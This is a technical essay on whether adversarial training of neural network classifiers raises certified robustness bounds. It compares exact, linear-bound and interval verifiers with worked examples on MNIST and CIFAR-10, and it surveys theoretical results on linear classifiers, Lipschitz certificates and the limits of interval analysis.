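# Whether Training on Adversarial Examples Raises Certified Robustness Bounds

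## What a certified bound is, how it is computed, and the kinds of training compared

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, scores each of several classes, and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described networks that did well on unmodified images but misclassified them after changes too small for a person to notice.

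Researchers have responded to adversarial examples in two ways. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples against the current version of the network and train it on them. In certification, they leave the network unchanged and try to prove that it is robust. A certified robustness bound is a proof that no change below a given size to one particular input can alter the classifier's answer.

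Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack, which should leave more robustness to prove, but it may not raise their certified bounds. Nearly all the programs that compute these bounds prove less robustness than the network has, and the gap depends on the network's weights, which training changes. So a bound can grow because the network has become more robust or because it has become easier to analyse. It can also stay the same while the network becomes much harder to fool.

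### The true distance and the bounds on either side of it

Ideally, we would know each input's minimum adversarial distortion, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as the size of the smallest change that turns the input into an adversarial example. Most work on certification measures size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and uses ε for the limit on it. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel at once by up to a tenth of the full range. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images.

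Finding the minimum exactly is expensive, so people approach it from both sides. An attacker who finds an adversarial example at distance 0.2 has shown that the minimum is 0.2 or less. A proof that no adversarial example lies within 0.05 shows that the minimum is at least 0.05. For every input, then:

certified bound ≤ minimum adversarial distortion ≤ distance found by an attack

The middle term depends only on the network and the input, while the outer two also depend on the tools used to compute them. Better tools move the outer terms closer to the middle one without any change to the network.

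Two attacks turn up throughout this literature, and both use the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training drives down; it is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

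x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct class and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst possible change. Because it is not, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and resetting any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the limit. Attackers usually run PGD several times from random starting points inside the permitted region and keep the worst result.

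PGD is a strong attack, but its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts found no adversarial example at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

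### The data sets and the usual radii

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, and most of it from four data sets. The radii differ by a factor of about a hundred across these data sets, so a bound means little without the name of its data set. A radius of 1/255 is one step of eight-bit pixel brightness.

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. The usual test radii are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which are large, but the digits are nearly black and white and stay legible.
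- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255.
- GTSRB holds photographs of German traffic signs in more than forty classes. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, train on attacks of 8/255 there and look for bounds in steps of 1/255.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a full-sized input has 150,528 numbers. Certification by the methods below barely reaches it: Gowal and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, tested ε = 1/255, and still could not certify 93.87% of them, where a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 99.9%.

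### Two scores, and how a yes-or-no answer becomes a number

A certified bound applies to a single input, so comparing two training methods requires a measure that gives one number per network. The literature uses two such measures. The mean certified bound is the average of the bounds over a set of test inputs. Certified accuracy at a fixed ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at that ε.

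The mean certified bound and certified accuracy can rank networks differently. A few inputs with very large bounds raise the mean but add little to certified accuracy, which ignores how far a bound extends beyond ε. Inputs that the network misclassifies even without perturbation count as failures in certified accuracy, but researchers commonly leave them out of the mean, so a network can lose ordinary accuracy and keep a high mean.

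Even for one network, the share of images on which it is robust depends on ε, and the choice of ε can change which of two networks ranks higher. Bosman and colleagues compared ordinary MNIST networks on images that each classified correctly. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. They propose reporting the whole distribution of bounds, from which a reader can find the robust share at any ε.

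The inequality between distances has a counterpart at fixed ε. The share of inputs that an attack fools is at most the share that have an adversarial example within ε, which is at most the share that a verifier fails to certify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports all three shares for small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the network on 4.11% of test images, 4.38% had an adversarial example, and the best earlier verifier failed to certify 5.82%. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the three shares were 39.22%, 48.98% and 62.49%. At the smaller radius, the attack and verifier figures were both within 1.5 percentage points of the true share. At the larger one, PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the test images, and the earlier verifier failed to certify about 13.5%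 that were robust.

Most verifiers only check whether an input is robust at a given ε, so finding a bound takes a binary search. A proof at some ε covers every smaller radius, and an adversarial example at some ε rules out every larger one. The search starts with a guess, raises ε after a proof and lowers it after a failure, and stops when the gap between the largest proven ε and the smallest failed ε is small enough.

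Bosman and colleagues did this for MNIST over a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and about 0.4. If the verifier proved robustness at 0.003 and found an adversarial example at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. A binary search over 200 values takes at most eight queries if every query returns an answer. Their searches averaged 12.68 queries per image because some queries ran out of time or memory. Running two queries in parallel lowered the average to 11.78, but each image still took almost two hours. Where the verifier gave no answer for the values between a proof and an adversarial example, they kept the lower value because only that value had a proof. A published bound therefore depends on the time limit as well as the network, and a network that is slow to verify will tend to look less robust than it is.

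### A small network to try the verifiers on

The central component in this area is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a number z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The layers between the ReLUs only compute weighted sums, which are easy to analyze. For a given input and ε, a verifier first computes a range for each unit's incoming number, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the unit is on throughout the region and passes its input through unchanged. If u is at most 0, the unit is off and outputs 0. If the range straddles zero, the unit is called unstable, because some permitted changes switch it on and others switch it off. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle unstable units.

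A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show the differences. Suppose its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, is

m(x) = 1 + k · ReLU(x + 1) − k · ReLU(x + 0.5)

where k is a positive weight. The input to certify is x = 0, and an adversarial example would be a nearby x at which m falls below zero. There is none, at any distance. The first ReLU in the formula always has the larger incoming number, so its output is never smaller than the other's, and the margin never falls below 1. That holds for every k. In the region above x = −0.5, where both units are on, the two slopes cancel and the margin sits at 1 + k/2. A network with k = 1 and one with k = 10 are therefore equally robust, in the strongest sense of the word.

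### Exact verification

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves robustness at ε or produces an adversarial example. The common route, which Tjeng and colleagues take, is to write the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program: a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. For an unstable unit with incoming number z and output y, they introduce a switch a and require

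y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0, a ∈ {0, 1}

These constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then looks for an input within ε at which some wrong class scores higher than the right one. Any such input is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that the constraints have no solution, it has proved that no adversarial example exists within ε.

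Solvers use branch and bound instead of trying every combination of switches in turn. The solver first computes a quick lower limit on the margin for the whole region. If the limit is above zero, the region is certified. If not, the solver splits the region, for instance into the part where some unstable unit is on and the part where it is off, and computes a new limit for each part. It keeps splitting only the parts whose limit is not positive. On the small network, the margin is 1 + k/2 with both units on. With only the ReLU(x + 1) unit on, x lies between −1 and −0.5 and the margin is 1 + k(x + 1), which is at least 1. With both off, it is exactly 1. No x turns on the other unit alone, so these three cases cover every x. The margin is positive in all of them, so exact verification certifies the input at every ε, for both k = 1 and k = 10.

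Complete verification can be slow because each unstable unit can double the number of cases. Finding the minimum distortion in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast on every instance. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 units. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster, largely because it did more work to rule units stable before the search began. It computed rough limits for each unit with a fast method and used a slower, tighter method only where the rough limits straddled zero.

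This can work very well. On one MNIST network with 48,064 units, only about 312 were unstable on average at ε = 0.1, and the solver took 46 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, the solver ran out of time on just 0.31% of images. But both networks came from certified training, which aims to make proofs easy, so these results are weak evidence of how the solver would do on arbitrary networks of the same size.

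Newer complete verifiers use the linear bounds described in the next section within branch and bound. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's verification competitions in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Bosman and colleagues used it on their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks but found that complete verification still required too much computation for some of them. Complete verifiers cannot handle networks with billions of weights.

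### Linear bounds

An incomplete verifier runs faster but doesn't guarantee an answer. It checks a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. The network is safe if the whole set is safe, but if part of the set is unsafe, the result is inconclusive because that part may contain only outputs the network can't produce.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind. CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN sets that slope to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Stable units are already linear,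 so they need no such bounds.

The method then works backwards from the output. To get a lower limit on the margin, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer by its lower line if the unit's weight in the margin is positive, and by its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before. The method repeats the step, layer by layer, until only the input pixels remain. The lowest value of the final expression over all changes up to ε is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If that is above zero for every rival class, the input is certified. The limits l and u for each layer come from applying the same procedure to the layers before it. They widen as ε grows, so there is no direct formula for the largest certifiable ε, and CROWN, too, needs a binary search to find it.

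On the small network, both units are on when ε is at most 0.5. The lines then coincide with the units, so the linear bound is exact. The slopes cancel, as they do in the network, and the lower limit is 1 + k/2. Beyond 0.5 the ReLU(x + 0.5) unit becomes unstable, but the relaxed minimum still equals the true one up to ε = 1. After that both units are unstable and the lower limit drops to 1 + k(1 − ε), which is above zero only while ε is below 1 + 1/k. The linear bound therefore certifies a radius of 2.0 for k = 1 and 1.1 for k = 10, although every radius is safe.

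Zhang and colleagues estimate that CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network with m layers of n units. This is polynomial, whereas complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. On a single processor core, one image took about 3.6 seconds on a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, and about 49 seconds on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer. Compared with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope, choosing the lower line's slope separately for each unit raised the average ℓ∞ bound by 21% on that MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The bounds were still small, at 0.00997 on the MNIST network and 0.00169 on the CIFAR-10 one, the latter less than half of a single brightness step.

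These bounds can be small because the network is not robust or because the verifier underestimates its robustness. Tjeng and colleagues measured the verifier's effect on networks small enough to solve exactly, by comparing the true minimum distortion with the bounds from several linear methods of the time. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified bound was less than half the true value, and the gap was wider for deeper networks. The comparison did not include CROWN, but an improvement of a fifth or a quarter would narrow a gap of that size without closing it.

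### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes even less computation. It tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the network. The starting range for each pixel is its value plus or minus ε. At a layer of weighted sums, Gowal and colleagues compute the middle and half-width of each range. If W holds the layer's weights and b its constants, the middles μ become Wμ + b and the half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the new limits are the ReLU of the old ones. The final layer doesn't need a separate range for each class score, because one can bound the difference between two scores directly, which gives a slightly tighter result.

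The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it ignores how the units' values depend on one another. Suppose two units read only the same pixel, each with a positive weight. Their weighted inputs rise and fall together, so one cannot be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, but their intervals allow that combination.

The small network shows the damage. Within ε of zero, and for ε up to 1, the ReLU(x + 1) unit can be as low as 1 − ε and the ReLU(x + 0.5) unit as high as 0.5 + ε. Intervals combine these two values, although the first needs x = −ε and the second needs x = +ε. The lower limit on the margin comes out as

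1 + k(1 − ε) − k(0.5 + ε) = 1 + k(0.5 − 2ε)

which is positive only while ε is below 0.25 + 0.5/k. For k = 1 that is 0.75, and for k = 10 it is 0.30. Raising k further takes the bound towards 0.25 and no lower. At ε = 0.30 both units are on and the true margin is completely flat, and still the interval method can prove nothing for k = 10.

| Largest radius certified at x = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
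| Exact verification | no limit | no limit |
| Linear bounds (CROWN's choice of lines) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Intervals | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Two equally robust networks thus get interval bounds that differ by a factor of two and a half. Someone comparing these bounds would conclude that the k = 1 network was trained by the better method. An exact verifier would give both networks the same bound. This is the main reason to treat exact and approximate results on adversarial training as separate bodies of evidence.

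How loose interval bounds are on real networks depends heavily on training. Gowal and colleagues describe them as often loose for arbitrary networks, but show that training on the interval bound makes them nearly tight. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone left 8.21% of images uncertified on such a network, compared with 8.05% for a near-exact solver. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, at 55.88% compared with 49.98%.

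A fourth method, randomised smoothing, gets its guarantee from a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, without analysing the network's units.

### Why a CLEVER score is not a certificate

Some comparisons of training methods report a number that looks like a certified bound but is not one. One example is Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score, which is based on a sound theorem. If the margin at an input is g and changes at a rate of at most L anywhere nearby, it cannot reach zero within a distance of g/L. This distance would be a certified bound if CLEVER used the true L.

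Nobody can search a region with thousands of dimensions for its steepest point, so CLEVER estimates L. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input, computes the size of the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a curve to these values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and takes the curve's upper endpoint as its estimate of L. If no sample falls near the steepest point, this estimate can be too low, which makes the score too high, and the score can then exceed the true distortion.

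Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. For up to 25% of the images, the ℓ2 score was larger than the distance to an adversarial example that an attack had already found, so the supposed safe radius was wrong. This happened on 4% of images or fewer for two other ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues point out that the overshoot on Inception-v3 was fairly small. That is a fair defence of using CLEVER to rank networks roughly, but not of using it as a guarantee.

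Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist close by. It makes attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Goodfellow showed that it does the same to CLEVER. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded with a version that handles one source of masking, input transformations with no usable gradient, by replacing them with a differentiable substitute when computing gradients. This version gives a better estimate but not a certified bound. Zhang and Weng, who worked on both CLEVER and CROWN, state in the CROWN paper that the CLEVER score is not a certified lower bound.

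This matters especially for adversarial training, because it changes the gradients that CLEVER samples. A network may score higher after adversarial training because its safe radius is larger, or because its gradients are small at the sampled points but large elsewhere.

### Standard, adversarial and certified training

Standard training is ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss on unmodified training examples, without using other points in each example's neighbourhood.

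Adversarial training comes in two main forms. One, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used when they introduced FGSM in 2014, averages the loss on each clean example with the loss on its FGSM version. They recomputed the attack at every step against the current weights, so the network could not memorise a fixed set of adversarial inputs.

Madry and colleagues gave the idea its now standard form a few years later, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

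minimise over the weights: the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum of L(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss for one example. They approximate it with PGD and train on the PGD examples instead of the clean ones. In later papers, "adversarial training" or "PGD training" without more detail usually refers to this version.

Two experiments that both use adversarial training can differ in several settings, including the attack, the training radius and the number of PGD steps. Bosman and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with FGSM at 0.2 and with PGD at 0.3. The training radius need not equal the test radius. Gowal and colleagues, for example, report a network adversarially trained at 0.2 and tested at ε = 0.1. More PGD steps make training slower. With seven steps, one pass over the MNIST training set took Gowal and colleagues 8.5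 seconds on a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training.

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a verifier, which computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, often using intervals. The weights are then adjusted to reduce that bound. The resulting networks are easier to certify but often less accurate on unmodified inputs.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the objectives of adversarial and certified training. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because an attack finds some bad point within ε but not necessarily the worst one. A certificate requires an upper bound on that loss to be small. Certified training minimises such a bound, while adversarial training never computes one.

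The two-unit network illustrates what can go wrong, but it was built by hand and doesn't show what happens in trained networks. Take ε = 0.3 and suppose training can set k to either 1 or 10. At the clean input, the margin is 1.5 for k = 1 and 6 for k = 10. A larger margin means a lower loss, so standard training selects k = 10. Both margins are constant within 0.3 of the input, so even an exhaustive attack finds nothing lower, and adversarial training also selects k = 10. The interval lower limit on the margin, however, is 0.9 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 10, so training on that limit would select k = 1. Standard and adversarial training therefore both select the network with the smaller certified bound.

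## What theory predicts for networks trained on attacks

In the two-unit example, adversarial training favoured the network with the smaller certified bound. This cannot happen with a linear classifier if the attack and the certificate use the same norm. In that case, theory clearly predicts that adversarial training raises the certified bound, and the proof also shows which property of linear classifiers deep networks lack.

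### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b, and picks one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. If the true label y is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, the margin on an input is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is correct.

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can lower the margin by ε|wᵢ| through pixel i. The pixels don't interact, so the attacker can choose the harmful direction for each one separately. The worst input is x′ = x − εy·sign(w), and the margin there is

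y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This reaches zero at

ε = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁

If we ignore the limits on pixel brightness, this is the minimum adversarial distortion. It is also a certified bound, because the worst case came from a formula rather than a search.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). FGSM finds the worst input exactly in this case, so training on FGSM examples minimises

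log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The formula printed in their paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would reward large weights on examples of the negative class. Substituting the worst-case input given in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) produces the version above, which is right for both classes.)

A verifier certifies an input at ε exactly when its worst-case margin is positive. The adversarial loss therefore relates to certified accuracy as the ordinary loss relates to ordinary accuracy, and adversarial training of a linear classifier is a form of certified training. Attack results on such a classifier also serve as certificates. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Because the model is linear, 99% is the exact share of vulnerable images,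 so certified accuracy at 0.25 is 1%. For a deep network, 99% would be only a lower limit on that share.

The choice of loss can greatly affect the radius. Suppose an input of the positive class has one feature with value 1 and 100 features with value 0.1, and b = 0. Giving every feature a weight of 1 yields a margin of 11 and a radius of 11/101, or about 0.109. Using only the first feature yields a margin of 1 and a radius of 1. Equal weights give a lower standard loss because their margin is larger. At ε = 0.5, however, the worst-case margin is −39.5 for equal weights and 0.5 for the single feature, so the single feature gives a lower adversarial loss.

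This comparison is slightly unfair to standard training, since multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss but not the radius. A fairer one compares the weights that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. If the training set is this input and its mirror image, −x, in the other class, every step of standard training moves the weights in the direction of x, so they stay proportional to the feature values. In adversarial training at ε = 0.5, each unit of weight on the strong feature adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the worst-case margin, but each unit on a weak feature subtracts 0.4, so the weak features end up with no weight.

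| Weights | Margin | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 11 | 101 | 0.109 | 1.09 |
| Proportional to x (standard training) | 2 | 11 | 0.182 | 1.41 |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.05 | 1.45 | 5.95 | 0.244 | 1.35 |
| First feature only (adversarial training at ε = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial training with attacks of size 0.5 makes the certified ℓ∞ radius more than five times as large as standard training does. With attacks of size 0.05, the radius is only about a third larger, because the weak features still help after the attack, so training keeps them.

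Training on ℓ∞ attacks lowers the ℓ2 radius, shown in the last column, from 1.41 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that if the attacker's limit is on the ℓp norm, the radius is the margin divided by the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ2 attacks, q is also 2, and weights proportional to x give the largest possible radius on this input. Standard training already finds these weights. So even in the linear case, adversarial training raises the certified radius only if the certificate is for the kind of attack used in training.

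Theory also predicts that robustness lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Zhao describes data in which one feature usually equals the label and many others are each shifted only slightly towards it. Averaging the weak features classifies clean inputs very well, but an attack about as large as the shift can reverse all of them at once. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore these features and loses the accuracy they provide.

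Goodfellow and colleagues compare the ε‖w‖₁ term with weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The adversarial penalty is instead inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the worst-case margin is well above zero. Training therefore moves the decision boundary more than ε away from the inputs but does little to move it much further. If the classifier can't fit the data, the penalty makes the fit worse.

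### Why the argument stops at deep networks

An attack, as noted earlier, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a certificate needs an upper bound. For each training example,

loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verifier's upper bound on the loss

For a linear classifier, the loss an attack finds, the true worst-case loss, and the certified upper bound on that loss are all equal, so lowering the first also lowers the certified bound. In a deep network, the three can differ, so lowering the loss under attack may not lower the certified bound.

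The attack used in training may not find the worst-case perturbation, so adversarial training guarantees no robustness even against attackers restricted to a fixed ε, as the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out. In practice, the gap between the loss under that attack and the worst-case loss may be small if the attack is strong.

The gap between the true worst-case loss and the certified upper bound on it, called the slack, is a bigger problem for certification. If adversarial training lowers the true worst-case loss by 2 but raises the slack by 3, the network becomes more robust while its certified bound gets worse by 1. The adversarial loss does not depend on the slack, so minimizing it does not directly reduce the slack.

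It may still fall as a side effect. For a small ε, the loss after an FGSM step is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

so training on FGSM examples penalises steep gradients at the training inputs. A network can flatten its gradients by using smaller weights, which usually tightens the verifier's bounds. It can also keep large weights and arrange for their effects to cancel, as in the two-unit example, and then a crude verifier proves very little. The adversarial loss can be equally low either way.

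Theory therefore makes different predictions for different verifiers. A complete verifier has no slack if it finishes, so strong adversarial training should raise its bounds whenever the training makes the network truly more robust on test inputs. For an incomplete verifier, the argument doesn't predict whether the bounds will rise or fall. Two lines of work draw stronger conclusions by adding assumptions about how smoothly the network behaves.

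### Guarantees from the steepness of the margin

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extend the linear formula to any classifier with continuous gradients. Let mⱼ(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class j, and let Sⱼ(R) be the steepest slope of mⱼ anywhere within distance R of x. The prediction can't change within a distance of

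max over R of: min( R, min over j of mⱼ(x) / Sⱼ(R) )

The CLEVER score uses the same division of margin by slope. The limit on the slope holds only within distance R, so the guarantee can't exceed R. A larger R permits a larger guarantee, but the larger ball may contain steeper points, which reduce the result of the division. A binary search finds the R that gives the largest guarantee. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact robustness radius.

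Hein and Andriushchenko compute a proven upper limit on the slope for networks with one hidden layer, whereas CLEVER estimates it. Their hidden units use softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. Within a ball around x, each unit's slope has a lowest and a highest possible value. To cover the worst case, the bound uses the highest values where a pair of units adds to the steepness and the lowest where the pair reduces it.

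An alternative that takes less computation multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each layer, which gives one slope for the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko found that their local bound certified radii up to eight times as large as this global bound did. They expect the global bound to be useless for deep networks, where the overestimates multiply.

They also tested adversarial training, so their paper is an early direct answer to the question. The networks had 1,024 hidden units, and half of every training batch consisted of adversarial examples with perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average certified ℓ2 radius and the average distance at which an attack succeeded. Random rotations and crops, which also add altered images to the training set, left the CIFAR-10 bounds basically unchanged and did not make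 the MNIST networks more robust.

Adversarial training can therefore raise a proven bound in a nonlinear network without computing it, and here it did so in a different norm from the one used in training. The FGSM formula suggests a reason. Adversarial training reduces slopes at the training points, and the certificate improves if nearby slopes fall too. But these networks had only one hidden layer, so the bound had little chance to accumulate slack, and the CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers. The computation needed for the bound grows rapidly with depth, and for a 32-layer residual network, Hein and Andriushchenko could report only the distances found by attacks.

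### A certificate for attacks that pay for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the attack so that it reliably finds the worst case. Their attacker has no fixed limit ε but pays a price γ for distance. Starting from an example z₀, the attacker looks for the input z that achieves

φ(z₀) = max over z of [ loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) ]

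where c is the cost of moving from z₀ to z, in their experiments the squared ℓ2 distance. Training then uses z in place of z₀. A high γ keeps the attacker close to the original, and a low γ permits large changes.

The method needs a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If γ is greater than L, the penalty term curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the expression in brackets has a single peak and ordinary gradient ascent finds it. The gap between the attack and the worst case then disappears, as it does for a linear classifier, though for a different reason.

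The certificate covers every data distribution P that an attacker can produce from the original one at an average cost of at most ρ. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples Z₁, …, Zₙ,

worst average loss over all such P ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ(Zᵢ) + sₙ(t)

The first two terms follow from the definition of φ. For any z, the loss is at most φ(z₀) plus γ times the transport cost from z₀ to z, so averaging over examples bounds the average loss by the average of φ plus γρ. The term sₙ(t) accounts for the difference between the training sample and the whole population, and shrinks as n grows. The inequality holds for any weights, including those from standard training. This version of adversarial training minimises the average of φ, which is the part of the certificate that depends on the data and the weights.

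For deep networks, this is the closest analogue of the linear result, but it bounds the average loss and does not give each image its own safe radius. The bound implies a rough floor on robust accuracy. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the certified average is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of inputs can have an adversarial example within the cost limit, but the certificate doesn't identify them.

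The smoothness condition is also restrictive. ReLU has a kink at zero, so no finite L exists for ReLU networks, and Sinha and colleagues use the exponential linear unit instead because it is smooth. The guarantee also requires a large γ, which limits it to small perturbations. At lower γ the method is a heuristic like PGD training. Even at the setting they chose for MNIST, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images.

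The term sₙ(t) grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from the plots that compare the certificate with measured worst-case loss. A user can avoid the term by applying the inequality directly to a set of test examples, but the guarantee then covers only those examples. The paper plots the certificate only for their own method, so it shows that the certificate can be tight but not how much adversarial training improves on standard training.

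### What interval analysis can prove at best

Most certificates for ReLU networks come from relaxations, so training can help only if easily certified networks exist. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that they do exist for interval relaxations. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval output bounds that, for every box of inputs, are within the tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

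*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by the same group, proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis can't verify.

A one-dimensional case helps reconcile the two theorems. Suppose a point of class A lies at 0, points of class B lie at −2 and 2, and a positive output means A. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, so it classifies all three points correctly under any perturbation smaller than 1. But interval analysis around 0 allows for both ReLUs reaching the radius r at once, although x can't be positive and negative together. The resulting lower bound on the output is 1 − 2r, so the proof fails once r reaches 0.5.

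Another network does better:

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(−x − 1)

Both units are off around 0, so the interval output there is 1 at any radius up to 1. Around 2 and −2, the upper limit is 1 − 10(1 − r), which is negative for r below 0.9. Intervals therefore certify all three points at any radius below 0.9. Replacing 10 with 100 raises this limit to 0.99. For any radius below 1 chosen in advance, there is a network that intervals can certify at all three points, as Baader and colleagues' theorem suggests, but for each of these networks, intervals fail to certify all three points at some larger radius still below 1.

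The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, the 2021 paper constructs a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with interval-certified robustness at that radius. The number of points needed is on the order of one over the radius.

These results rule out perfect certificates from interval analysis but still allow good ones. They give no reason to expect adversarial training to find networks with such certificates. Finding a robust network may be hard even when no proof of robustness is required. Zhao describes learning problems for which robust classifiers exist and enough data would identify one, but no efficient algorithm can find one using only estimated averages over the data.

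### The ceiling set by overlapping classes

The data also limit certified robustness, whatever the training method or verifier. If some inputs could belong to either of two classes, even the best classifier gets some of them wrong. Statisticians call this unavoidable share of errors the Bayes error. Requiring robustness makes the problem worse, because the classifier must give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each input, and neighbourhoods of inputs from different classes can overlap even when the classes do not.

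Suppose class A is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and class B over the interval from 1 to 2, with half of all inputs in each. A boundary at 1 classifies everything correctly, so the Bayes error is zero. Robustness at ε = 0.1 also requires the correct label at every point within 0.1 of an input. The point 1.05 is within 0.1 of both an A input at 0.95 and a B input at 1.15. No classifier can give that point both labels, so at most one of the two inputs can be robustly correct. Every A input between 0.8 and 1 conflicts in the same way with the B input 0.2 above it. Together these inputs make up 20% of the data, and at least half of them must fail, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%, regardless of how the classifier is trained.

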